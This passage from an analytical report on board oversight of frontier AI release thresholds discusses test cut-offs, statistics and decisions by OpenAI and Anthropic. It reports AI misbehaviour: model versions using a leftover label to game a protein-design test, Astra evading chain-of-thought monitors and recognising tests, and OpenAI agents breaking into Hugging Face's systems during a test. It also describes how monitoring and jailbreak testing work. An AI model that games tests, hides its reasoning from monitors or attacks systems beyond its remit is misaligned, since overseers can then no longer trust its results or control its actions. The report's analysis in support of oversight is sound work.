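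OpenAI has also described the threshold more loosely elsewhere. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) first explains it as the ability to exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems", and gives the full wording further down. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the danger as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers, and "significantly" is the same vague word that appears in Anthropic's threshold. Such summaries are normal in public documents, but a board should specify which text governs a release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announces plans for further changes to the company's approach.

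### What a test score shows about harm

Developers cannot test a weapons threshold by asking novices to build a weapon, so OpenAI uses written tests and decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached the threshold. It has four such tests for help to novices with biological weapons. The table gives OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | Where the cut-off comes from | Cut-off | Score | Score if refusals count as correct |
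| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 322 questions on problems in virology experiments | Estimated 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| 108 questions on errors in published laboratory procedures | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| 60 questions on practical know-how that is hard to look up | The experts' most common answer to each question | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
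| 156 questions on errors in unpublished procedures | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the virology test, Astra answered written questions about failed experiments better than most virologists. An attack would also require a novice who wants to hurt people, notices that something has gone wrong, describes it well enough to get a useful answer, obtains the right materials, and carries out the instructions by hand. The test measures one part of this process, which OpenAI chose to measure because it thinks laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles.

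Even with exact cut-offs, staff can reach opposite conclusions by counting refusals differently. On the 60 questions about practical know-how, Astra's score is equivalent to 38 correct answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers. Its raw score of 63% is below the cut-off of 80%. If testers leave out the refusals, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio does in its own tests of OpenAI's models, the score is 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI counts refusals as correct, which gives 90%, to avoid underestimating a model that knows the answer but declines to give it. A criterion with a cut-off therefore has to specify how to count refusals.

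The cut-offs are uncertain. The 80th percentile of twelve scientists depends on how well two or three of them did, and a different twelve scientists could have produced quite a different figure. For newer tests of more advanced biological design, OpenAI relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits it is difficult to set a threshold for these tasks.

Under the Preparedness Framework, the scores inform a decision that also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Astra exceeded three of the four cut-offs, with refusals counted as correct, and OpenAI treated it as having reached the threshold. OpenAI added that laboratory studies might eventually change this conclusion. If Astra had exceeded only two cut-offs, the framework would not have determined whether it had reached the threshold.

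### Why weak testing makes a model look safer

Most shortcomings in a test make a model look less capable than it is, because testers have a deadline and a budget, while attackers may have months, better tools and unlimited attempts. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users may later get a model to do.

A test's time limit can change its result. Astra took 29 hours to make its first successful attack on the browser, so a 24-hour test would have recorded a failure.

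The number of attempts can also affect whether a model meets a threshold. In Irregular's tests of longer attacks, Astra solved nine of the ten challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. Either figure could describe what the model "can" do. For a danger that needs only one success, such as a break-in at a power station, a board would want to use the share of challenges solved at least once, which was 90%.

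Experienced developers also make mistakes in testing. In a review of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic found that some of its tests lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It judged that there was a low risk it had seriously underestimated its models' capabilities.

Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model turns known flaws into working attacks. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used another published flaw it recalled. OpenAI thinks such recall may have inflated the score, and built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. In a test of protein design, some unfinished versions of the model used a label the testers had left in the software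 to work out how many answers were correct.

Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use, a problem that OpenAI's framework includes among those needing more research.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

One way to measure something closer to real harm is to watch people do the work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models or with the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted five tasks in a real laboratory. Together the tasks resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, without making anything dangerous.

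The models made no significant difference to the main outcome, completion of the core set of tasks. About 5.2% of the group with AI completed them, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

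These results don't show whether a model can "significantly help" in Anthropic's sense. In Anthropic's threshold, "significantly" refers to whether the help matters. In statistics, a difference is significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large. A tiny effect can be statistically significant in a big enough trial, and a trial can fail to find a statistically significant difference even when the effect is large.

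That could easily have happened here, because only four of 77 people (5.2%) finished with AI and five of 76 (6.6%) without. By a standard calculation, these numbers are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by almost 80% to nearly tripling it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had.

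The trial also differs from the situation the threshold describes. Anthropic's wording covers groups as well as individuals, and obtaining and using a weapon as well as the laboratory work. A determined attacker might persist longer than a volunteer. The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have released several generations since. But Hong and colleagues measured what people did, which a written test can't do, and their result is a good reason not to treat a model's high score on a virology test as proof that novices can follow its advice.

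A developer that releases a model every few weeks can't run a trial like this each time, but it could run a large one every year or so and use the result to adjust the cut-offs on its written tests. If people who used a model that scored 55% on those tests did no better in the laboratory than people who worked without a model, the board would have evidence for a higher cut-off.

### How many tasks a test needs

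Chance affects scores on automated tests too. Suppose a board approves a test in which models try to break into simulated company networks. Management may release a model without extra safeguards only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate lies below 50%. The interval is the range of true success rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, the upper end is approximately

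*p* + 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A model that solves 42 of 100 tasks fails because the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is 0.42 + 1.96 × 0.049, or about 52%, which is above the 50% limit. A model that solves 168 of 400 tasks has the same 42% success rate but passes, because its upper end is about 47%. The larger test gives the board better grounds for believing that the true rate is below 50%.

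A model passes if it solves at most 40 tasks out of 100, or at most 180 out of 400. A model with a true success rate of 42% has a 38% chance of passing the 100-task test and a 90% chance of passing the 400-task test. A model with a true rate of 50% has about a 3% chance of passing either. The longer test therefore helps a model that should pass without making it much easier for one that should fail, which gives managers who want to launch a reason to pay for it.

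If the board had instead required additional safeguards only when the *lower* end of the interval was above 50%, a model that solved 59 of 100 tasks would not need them, because its lower end is about 49%. A company would then benefit from running small tests, which give wider intervals. Directors who know no statistics can still ask whether uncertainty counts for or against adding safeguards.

Risk appetite statements should also forbid repeated attempts to pass. A model with a true success rate of 50% would have about a one in four chance of passing at least once if staff gave it ten separate tests of 100 fresh tasks each. Management could then show the board a pass and leave out the failures.

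The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. If staff create 400 tasks by writing four slight variations of each of 100 original tasks, a model that solves one variation will usually solve the others, and the board may learn little more than it would from the original 100.

The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's biology tests. On the 108 questions about published procedures, Astra scored 45.4% with refusals counted as correct, which OpenAI recorded as below the 54% cut-off. If the score came from a single run, the upper end of its interval would be about 55%, and under the board's stricter rule OpenAI would not yet have shown that Astra was below the cut-off. This wouldn't have changed OpenAI's decision about Astra, because Astra exceeded the other three cut-offs.

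A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which tasks were in the test. It doesn't account for testers missing the best way to use the model, or for simulated networks being easier to attack than real ones.

### Whether to fix the numbers in advance

Anthropic says it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Part of its reasoning, given when it revised the policy in October 2024, was that tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers or be much stricter than the threshold they stand for. It also found that its most accurate tests changed too often for advance board approval to remain practical. The company now asks its staff to argue from all the evidence that a model is safe enough. It acknowledges the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

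OpenAI's experience supports Anthropic's point about how quickly tests go out of date. In its report on Astra, OpenAI retired two tests of advanced biological design and introduced three new ones. It also retired the two tests it had used to assess the High level in cybersecurity, because models now scored too well for the results to be informative. A board that had approved those tests for use over several years would now be relying on criteria that provide almost no information.

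Many researchers still want more numbers. The SaferAI study marked developers down for not stating what probability of harm they would accept. Ziosi and colleagues point to work that would use numerical risk tiers and models of particular scenarios to tie capability thresholds more closely to harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly objects that the framework mostly doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

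Leaving the details open can also make a policy less effective at its purpose. One of the people who developed the idea with METR in 2023 recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the aim was to make developers act with urgency. If a company has declared that it isn't safe to train a model with certain abilities until certain protections exist, it has a strong reason to build those protections in time. That reason is weaker if the company can wait until the model is finished to decide what counts as having those abilities.

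*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, says it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Anthropic is right that nobody can choose tests today for a model that will exist in three years. But a board can instead approve tests and cut-offs that expire after six months, which would cover about eight launch dates at Anthropic's recent pace. OpenAI already does something similar, since it sets its cut-offs before testing a model and replaces tests between models. It had started work on the new biology tests before it began testing Astra, and it published Astra's results on the old tests as well.

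A fixed cut-off based on the opinions of 14 experts may be far from the point at which a model becomes dangerous. It is still useful because management can't move it after seeing the score, and directors can find out later whether it was too high or too low.

### What a board can settle now

Some parts of a criterion depend on knowledge that nobody has yet, but many depend only on someone making a choice.

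| Part of the criterion | What the board can fix now | What someone still has to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests | The version of each test, the cut-off, the tools, time and attempts the model gets, and how to count refusals | Whether the test still resembles what attackers would do |
| Sample size | The number of independent tasks, the confidence interval, which end of it must pass, and a ban on retests to get a pass | Whether the tasks represent the danger well |
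| Baseline | A date, such as the tools available in 2021 | How much added help is too much |
| Safeguards | Which protections a model must have, and the minimum results they must achieve | Whether they will hold against methods nobody has tried yet |
| Evidence | Which reports must exist before a decision, including one from an outside tester | What to conclude when the reports conflict |

Under Anthropic's policy, its filters against help with known weapons must be at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen questions and answers. An outsider could check this by trying the same attacks on the current filters and on that first version. The comparison would reveal any loss of strength on those attacks, but not whether the first version was good enough.

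The judgements in the right-hand column will sometimes have no clear answer by the launch date. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. A threshold written as a simple yes-or-no condition does not cover that answer. A board can handle such cases by requiring management to treat a threshold as reached until the evidence rules it out. OpenAI tightened its controls for Astra before it had a final answer.

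Under this rule, two assessors could still disagree about what "significantly" means, but management would know to apply the stronger safeguards if either thought the model might have reached the threshold. A missing or badly run test would also trigger those safeguards, so the people who want to launch would have a reason to make sure the testing was thorough.

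## What happened when developers reached their own thresholds

In May 2025, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having reached a threshold without having established that it had. The threshold covered models that could help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crossed it needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which are stronger protections against misuse and theft of the model's weights.

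### Claude Opus 4 and the weapons threshold

The system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on tests and safeguards that Anthropic published with the model, describes a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. In its threat analysis, Anthropic treated an improvement of up to 2.8 times as an acceptable risk, and 5 times or more as a significant one.

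The result was therefore within Anthropic's own limit, but a small trial can't reliably distinguish 2.5 from 2.8. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, as it had been able to do for earlier models. It released the model on 22 May with ASL-3 safeguards. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which had helped people less in the trial, was released the same day with the older safeguards.

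Under the policy then in force, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was far enough below it. An outsider who knew that the staff had doubts could have predicted the decision. But the policy did not specify how much doubt was enough, so someone who knew only the trial result and the 2.8 figure would probably have predicted the opposite.

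The cautious choice was also easier because Anthropic had been preparing for it. In October 2024, seven months before the launch, Anthropic described the safeguards it was building for this level. They had four layers:

- controls on who could use the model with fewer restrictions
- classifiers that screen questions and answers as they pass through
- slower monitoring that examines conversations in more depth
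- a procedure for finding and fixing new jailbreaks

The plan was not binding, but it meant that Anthropic had something to switch on when the doubt arose.

On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic amended a footnote listing the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard did not have to stop. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new footnote excluded sophisticated insiders in general, as well as any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor and published it, and few companies could stop a skilled employee determined to steal. The change still deserved a director's attention, because the company narrowed a standard just before it had to meet it, which resembles JPMorgan's request for a higher limit while it was over the old one.

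The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision under the policy. They had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but neither body had to vote. Anthropic's page of policy updates has no entry on how the board responded.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the work of a junior researcher

The same policy was in force in February 2026, when Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic decided that the model could not, but called the assessment more subjective than it would like. The evidence included a survey of Anthropic's staff, none of whom thought the model could soon replace a junior colleague.

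These employees were well placed to judge because they used the model and knew the job. But a director could not have checked their answers by rerunning a test, and an outside assessor who asked a different group of researchers might have got different answers. The employees also worked for a company that wanted to sell the model, although nothing suggests that this affected their answers.

If Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write an argument identifying the most pressing risks of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and explaining how it had reduced them. Anthropic wrote something similar anyway, because when it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded it. It published a version of the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February,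 five days after releasing the model.

This promise was easier to apply than the threshold. Staff can compare two existing models on the same tests, but they can compare a model with a junior researcher only by deciding which parts of the job matter. The promise also made the judgment about the threshold less important, because Anthropic would do much of the same work either way. A board could do the same for any threshold that is hard to judge, by requiring the extra work once a model meets a simpler condition that it will reach earlier.

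An outsider could have predicted the sabotage report but not the finding on the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic treated the weapons threshold as crossed because it had doubts. In February 2026, it again found it hard to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, but concluded that the model was below it. Both decisions may have been right, since the evidence was different, but the policy didn't explain how to tell whether ruling out a threshold is difficult or impossible.

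Responsibility for the decision had not changed since the previous May. Anthropic's statement of 10 February mentions neither the board nor the Trust.

### Astra and the Critical level in cybersecurity

OpenAI took 27 days to get from its first public doubt about Astra to the model's release.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules |
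| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

Only part of the delay was due to the threshold. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its statement of 18 August, OpenAI cited both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. The two-week pause followed the break-in. The threshold led more directly to the rules on Astra, such as monitoring the model whenever it used tools, even outside training and tests.

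OpenAI describes this monitoring in enough detail for a board to adopt it. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. At Credit Suisse, where staff had no such deadline, a breach stayed open for eight months.

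The evidence for the designation also included two tests besides the attacks on a browser and an operating system. OpenAI recorded a 31.5% success rate for Astra on the second version of ExploitBench, which uses 20 serious recent flaws in the software that runs programs inside web browsers. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In the other test, Astra broke into ten of 22 targets modelled on software that OpenAI uses internally, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into one.

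On 1 September, OpenAI named two dangers that its safeguards had to cover. Criminals could use Astra to attack well-defended systems, or Astra could attack something without anyone asking it to. The company then released the model on different terms to different groups.

| Group | Terms of access |
| --- | --- |
| A limited set of organisations | Access from 3 September, with the full safeguards |
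| Paying ChatGPT users and software developers | Access in the following days |
| Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk | The model refuses a wider range of requests, and monitoring covers more of the account's activity |
| Vetted security specialists | Fewer refusals for defensive work, first for a small group of testers and then through a programme called Daybreak Blue |
| OpenAI's own staff | A test of the model's behaviour before internal use, then a period of restricted access |

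The order of access for the first two groups comes from Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026).

These terms greatly affected what people could get from the model. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a working demonstration of an attack under the standard safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Defenders need such demonstrations to tell which flaws are urgent. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of requests that included work outside the programme's purpose. A board could have approved ceilings for the 2.4% and 3.5% measures before the test. OpenAI published the results without saying what figures would have stopped the launch.

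The safeguards also had known weaknesses. On a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters and account checks provide further protection, so the remaining 8.5% is less alarming than it would be if the system relied on refusals alone. Four outside companies tested the whole system and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and the company added protections against them. The search had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot see, so the outside testers' lack of access may partly explain their result.

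Monitoring became less reliable just as OpenAI came to depend on it more. OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading its chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because it was much less inclined to break rules. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack forbidden systems in 56% of cases and Astra never did.

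That is encouraging, but Astra was also more likely to recognise a test. In simulated coding tasks, its reasoning showed signs of this in 8.8% of cases, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not prove a model is reliable in other settings. A criterion written beforehand could have required the chain of thought to remain at least as informative as before, and Astra would have failed it. Deciding whether better behaviour makes up for weaker monitoring means deciding how much risk to accept, and OpenAI did so for this launch without a published rule.

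### How much of the Astra decision was in the text

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified the safeguards required at that level. An outsider could therefore have predicted in July that a Critical finding would interrupt work on the model. OpenAI did pause a significant share of that work but continued smaller-scale training and testing under tighter controls. The outsider would have had little basis for predicting a release within four weeks.

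The timing was hard to predict because the framework did not specify the safeguards in advance. OpenAI had to define stricter security rules, implement them and judge whether the result was good enough within the same few weeks, while a finished model was ready for release. Its statement of 1 September required the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. Qualified outsiders could easily disagree about whether they did.

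OpenAI's decision on Astra has also made the threshold clearer for later models. On 22 September the company added results for a smaller model, GPT-6 Sol, and placed it below the Critical level based on automated tests. GPT-6 Sol had scored 5.5% on the new test of recent flaws, where Astra scored 31.5%. Anyone assessing another model can now compare it with both. A model that scored 6% would probably be below the threshold and one that scored 40% above it. OpenAI would have to make a new decision about a model that scored 18%, so a board might want to choose a cut-off between the two scores before such a model exists.

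When OpenAI describes who approved the safeguards for launch, it mentions a recommendation from its internal Safety Advisory Group and a determination by "OpenAI leadership", but not the board. "Leadership" could include directors, but the word more naturally refers to executives, and OpenAI didn't describe a board decision in its August statements either.

### A threshold met by models that did not exist yet

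Anthropic's next decision on automated AI research concerned the company's overall pace. The revised threshold can be reached if AI doubles the rate of progress, or if Anthropic expects it to.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of less than two. METR reviewed the report, including the parts Anthropic had kept confidential. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the confidential figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

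No one can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish a 1.97-fold speedup from a doubling. In Anthropic's illustration, a doubled pace means an 81-fold scale-up in a year, and a factor of 1.97 means about 76-fold. That difference is far smaller than the disagreements over which tests to use or how fast the field would have moved without AI.

Events then moved quickly, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors.

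| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic told investors or the public |
| --- | --- |
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and it might "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 9 November | It did not consider its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, but was uncertain |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

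On 5 November, between the second and third of these statements, AP (2026) reported that an independent monitoring group had found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That alone would not meet the threshold, which also requires that automation plausibly caused much of the increase.

The determination appears in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the revised prospectus it filed on 10 November. In the passage Zinner quotes, Anthropic bases the determination on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", and explicitly not on what it has observed from current ones. The Mythos 5.2 system card from the day before covered only that model, so the two statements are compatible.

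Letting a forecast count is reasonable because test results lag behind the research. Anthropic had admitted that it noticed one acceleration only after it had happened, so waiting for proof would have repeated that mistake.

But outsiders can't check the forecasts for future models, which METR lists among the material that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing publicly. Anthropic explained that it redacted information that could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold the forecasts from the public, but not from directors. In the passages Zinner quotes, Anthropic also doesn't specify which models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

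An outsider who knew only the policy could have said that such a finding was possible, because the wording allowed Anthropic to rely on expectations, but would have found the date hard to guess. The most useful clue was the company's 2 November filing, in which it said that the threshold might be close.

The finding had no immediate effect on releases. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.2 the day before and kept it available. It told investors that it was still evaluating the implications and would publish further reports. Its policy does include plans for this stage. Anthropic plans to record all critical development work and have AI systems search the record for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or other AI systems. It also plans to make its own search for jailbreaks more effective than the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. The policy also recommends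 stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

These plans concern how the company works and would apply even if it released nothing. A threshold that a company can meet through models it has not built is a poor release criterion, because there is no model to hold back. It could work better as a limit on research, or as an event that requires management to bring the board a plan by a fixed date.

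The prospectus is weak evidence that the board was involved. Under American securities law, a majority of a company's directors must sign a registration statement, and investors can sue them if it contains a material error. Anthropic's directors therefore had a personal reason to care whether the sentence about the threshold was true. But directors often sign through a representative, and they can sign a long document without having decided a particular question in it. Anthropic writes that "we" made the determination, without specifying who that was.

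The Trust may have known more, because Anthropic has had to brief it regularly since April 2026 and the Trust can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, but neither would normally show what the Trust had heard.

The setting may also have influenced the answer. A company has a legal reason to disclose a danger to investors early, because they can sue over omissions, and a commercial reason to decide that a model it wants to sell is below a threshold. Nothing shows that these incentives explain the difference between the two November documents, but a board should be wary if its lawyers describe a risk more frankly than the team preparing the launch.

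### The pause that no threshold required

On 30 November Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and wrote that it will last until the company's filters against misuse improve. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

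No threshold in Anthropic's policy required any of this. The finding of 10 November may have contributed, but it concerned automated research, whereas the release pause depends on filters that stop people from misusing a model. Amodei presents the company's measures as voluntary first steps towards principles he wants in legislation.

A month before the pause, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, from the first version of the prospectus, that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from admitting outside evaluators. That was a reasonable reading, since the company was using the prospectus to tell investors how it planned to compete. But in April, Anthropic had added a clarification to its policy that it remained free to stop development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it.

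Any board that approves standing release criteria should keep the same freedom. The criteria should allow management to release a model that meets them, but not require it to. Otherwise a manager with a new worry would first have to show that the model fails a test written before the worry existed.

A voluntary pause also shows that the board's criteria are incomplete if the model would have met every written condition and the chief executive still thinks it unsafe to release. At Anthropic the missing condition apparently concerns the strength of the filters. The board could ask what result would be good enough and add it to the criteria before releases resume. Otherwise, ending the pause will depend on judgement as much as starting it did, and by then there may be a finished model and customers waiting for it.

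The word "general" needs a definition too. Anthropic already offers Mythos 5.2 only to verified organisations, and a pause on general release could still let it launch models that way. A board can settle beforehand, in one sentence, whether a launch to a thousand vetted companies counts as general.

Dario Amodei is a director as well as chief executive, and the chair of the board, Daniela Amodei, is the company's president. But he announced the pause in an essay of his own, and that alone does not show whether the board approved the pause, heard about it beforehand or learned of it with everyone else.

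### What the written criteria decided

The texts were better at settling what should follow from a finding than at settling the finding itself.

| Decision | What the text settled beforehand | What people judged at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | If Anthropic can't rule the threshold out, it applies the stronger safeguards | Whether the doubt was serious enough |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Anthropic reports on the risk of sabotage for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5 | Whether the model could do a junior researcher's job |
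| Astra, August and September 2026 | A Critical model needs stronger protection during development as well as before release | Whether Astra was Critical, which protections it needed, and whether they were good enough |
| Automated research, November 2026 | An expected doubling of progress counts, even if nobody has observed it | The forecast, and what to do about it |
| Release pause, November 2026 | Anthropic may stop even when no rule requires it | Whether to stop, and when to resume |

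In all three cases where Anthropic or OpenAI announced that a threshold had been reached or could not be ruled out, the company chose the more cautious answer. This counts against the suspicion that developers will always read vague wording in their own favour. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the cautious answer still allowed the company to sell its models each time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on the day it announced the stronger safeguards, OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming the Critical level, and Mythos 5.2 stayed on the market. None of these cases shows what a developer would do if its own threshold meant delaying a launch by a year.

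The only decision that stopped general releases without setting a date to resume them was the one that no threshold required. The safeguards may have been good enough every time a threshold applied, leaving no reason to stop. Or the companies may have written their thresholds, or the safeguards attached to them, so that stopping was unlikely. Five decisions at two companies are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

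These cases suggest that a board's advance work would help most if it approved the safeguards for the next capability level before any model was close to needing them, even though it may never define a threshold that everyone would apply in the same way. Anthropic had described its ASL-3 safeguards seven months before it needed them, so it could apply them while still unsure whether they were required. OpenAI reached the Critical level before it had finished deciding what that level required, so the people who wrote the standard knew which model had to pass it and how long the launch had already been delayed.

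## Who may approve a release and when the board must

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether models are safe enough to release. Under the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report on its models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer approve the report and decide what it means for training and release. They then send the report, the criticism and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

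Directors therefore hear of a decision after it has been made. They also hear less often than Anthropic launches models, because Risk Reports come out every three to six months. At the company's recent pace, four to eight launch dates would fall between two reports. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when a new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones it has analysed, but the rule about informing the board mentions only Risk Reports. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the policy still required the chief executive and the officer to tell both bodies before going ahead.

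The policy gives the board a vote on two matters. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The board and the Trust must also approve a Risk Report if marginal risk (here, risk compared with that from other developers' models) plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead.

Whether this second vote is required depends on the argument for the release, not on how dangerous the model is. If the chief executive and the officer justify the release by its strong safeguards, they don't need this vote, even for a model that can automate AI research. The officer also interprets the policy and so decides whether the comparison played a major role, even though a vote would take the final say away from the officer and the chief executive.

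The Trust's power over a single release is similarly limited. It can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Except in the marginal-risk case, its influence comes mainly from electing most of the directors.

### OpenAI's board and its safety committee

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, a month after its board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days. Thorbecke reported in *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models* that executives would decide on releases and the board could reverse their decisions. OpenAI (2023) also promised directors a monthly report and relevant documents "without needing to proactively ask", which mattered because directors can't reverse a decision they don't know about.

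In May 2024 OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee to advise it. According to OpenAI (2024), Altman was one of the four directors who led the committee. By September the board had decided to make it an independent oversight committee, and the company's list of members no longer included Altman. The new chair was Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

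OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. The committee was also to approve a framework with "clearly defined success criteria for model launches", which is very close to a board approving standing release criteria.

Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, by contrast, the chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions, including how much residual risk to accept. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel that the executives appoint, advises on each release. Changes to the framework follow the same process. OpenAI kept the board's power to reverse a decision and gave the committee "visibility" and the right to demand reports. But the part of the framework on decision-making no longer includes the monthly report or the promise to provide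 documents without being asked.

The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by its nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for not objecting to the change. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit and can halt a release even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The company must also give the committee, by contract, an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On those questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

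The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments. Kolter cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett told LAist that the deal was meant to give the committee a "pretty active role".

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the reorganisation, quotes testimony Kolter gave in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and its questions had held up a model on many other occasions. He reported no resistance from the company. The testimony does not cover which models the committee delayed or why, so outsiders can't judge whether it stepped in at the right moments.

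The coalition also found no sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff. OpenAI has not published the contract containing the approval right, so outsiders don't know which decisions count as "safety and security" or whether every major release needs the committee's approval.

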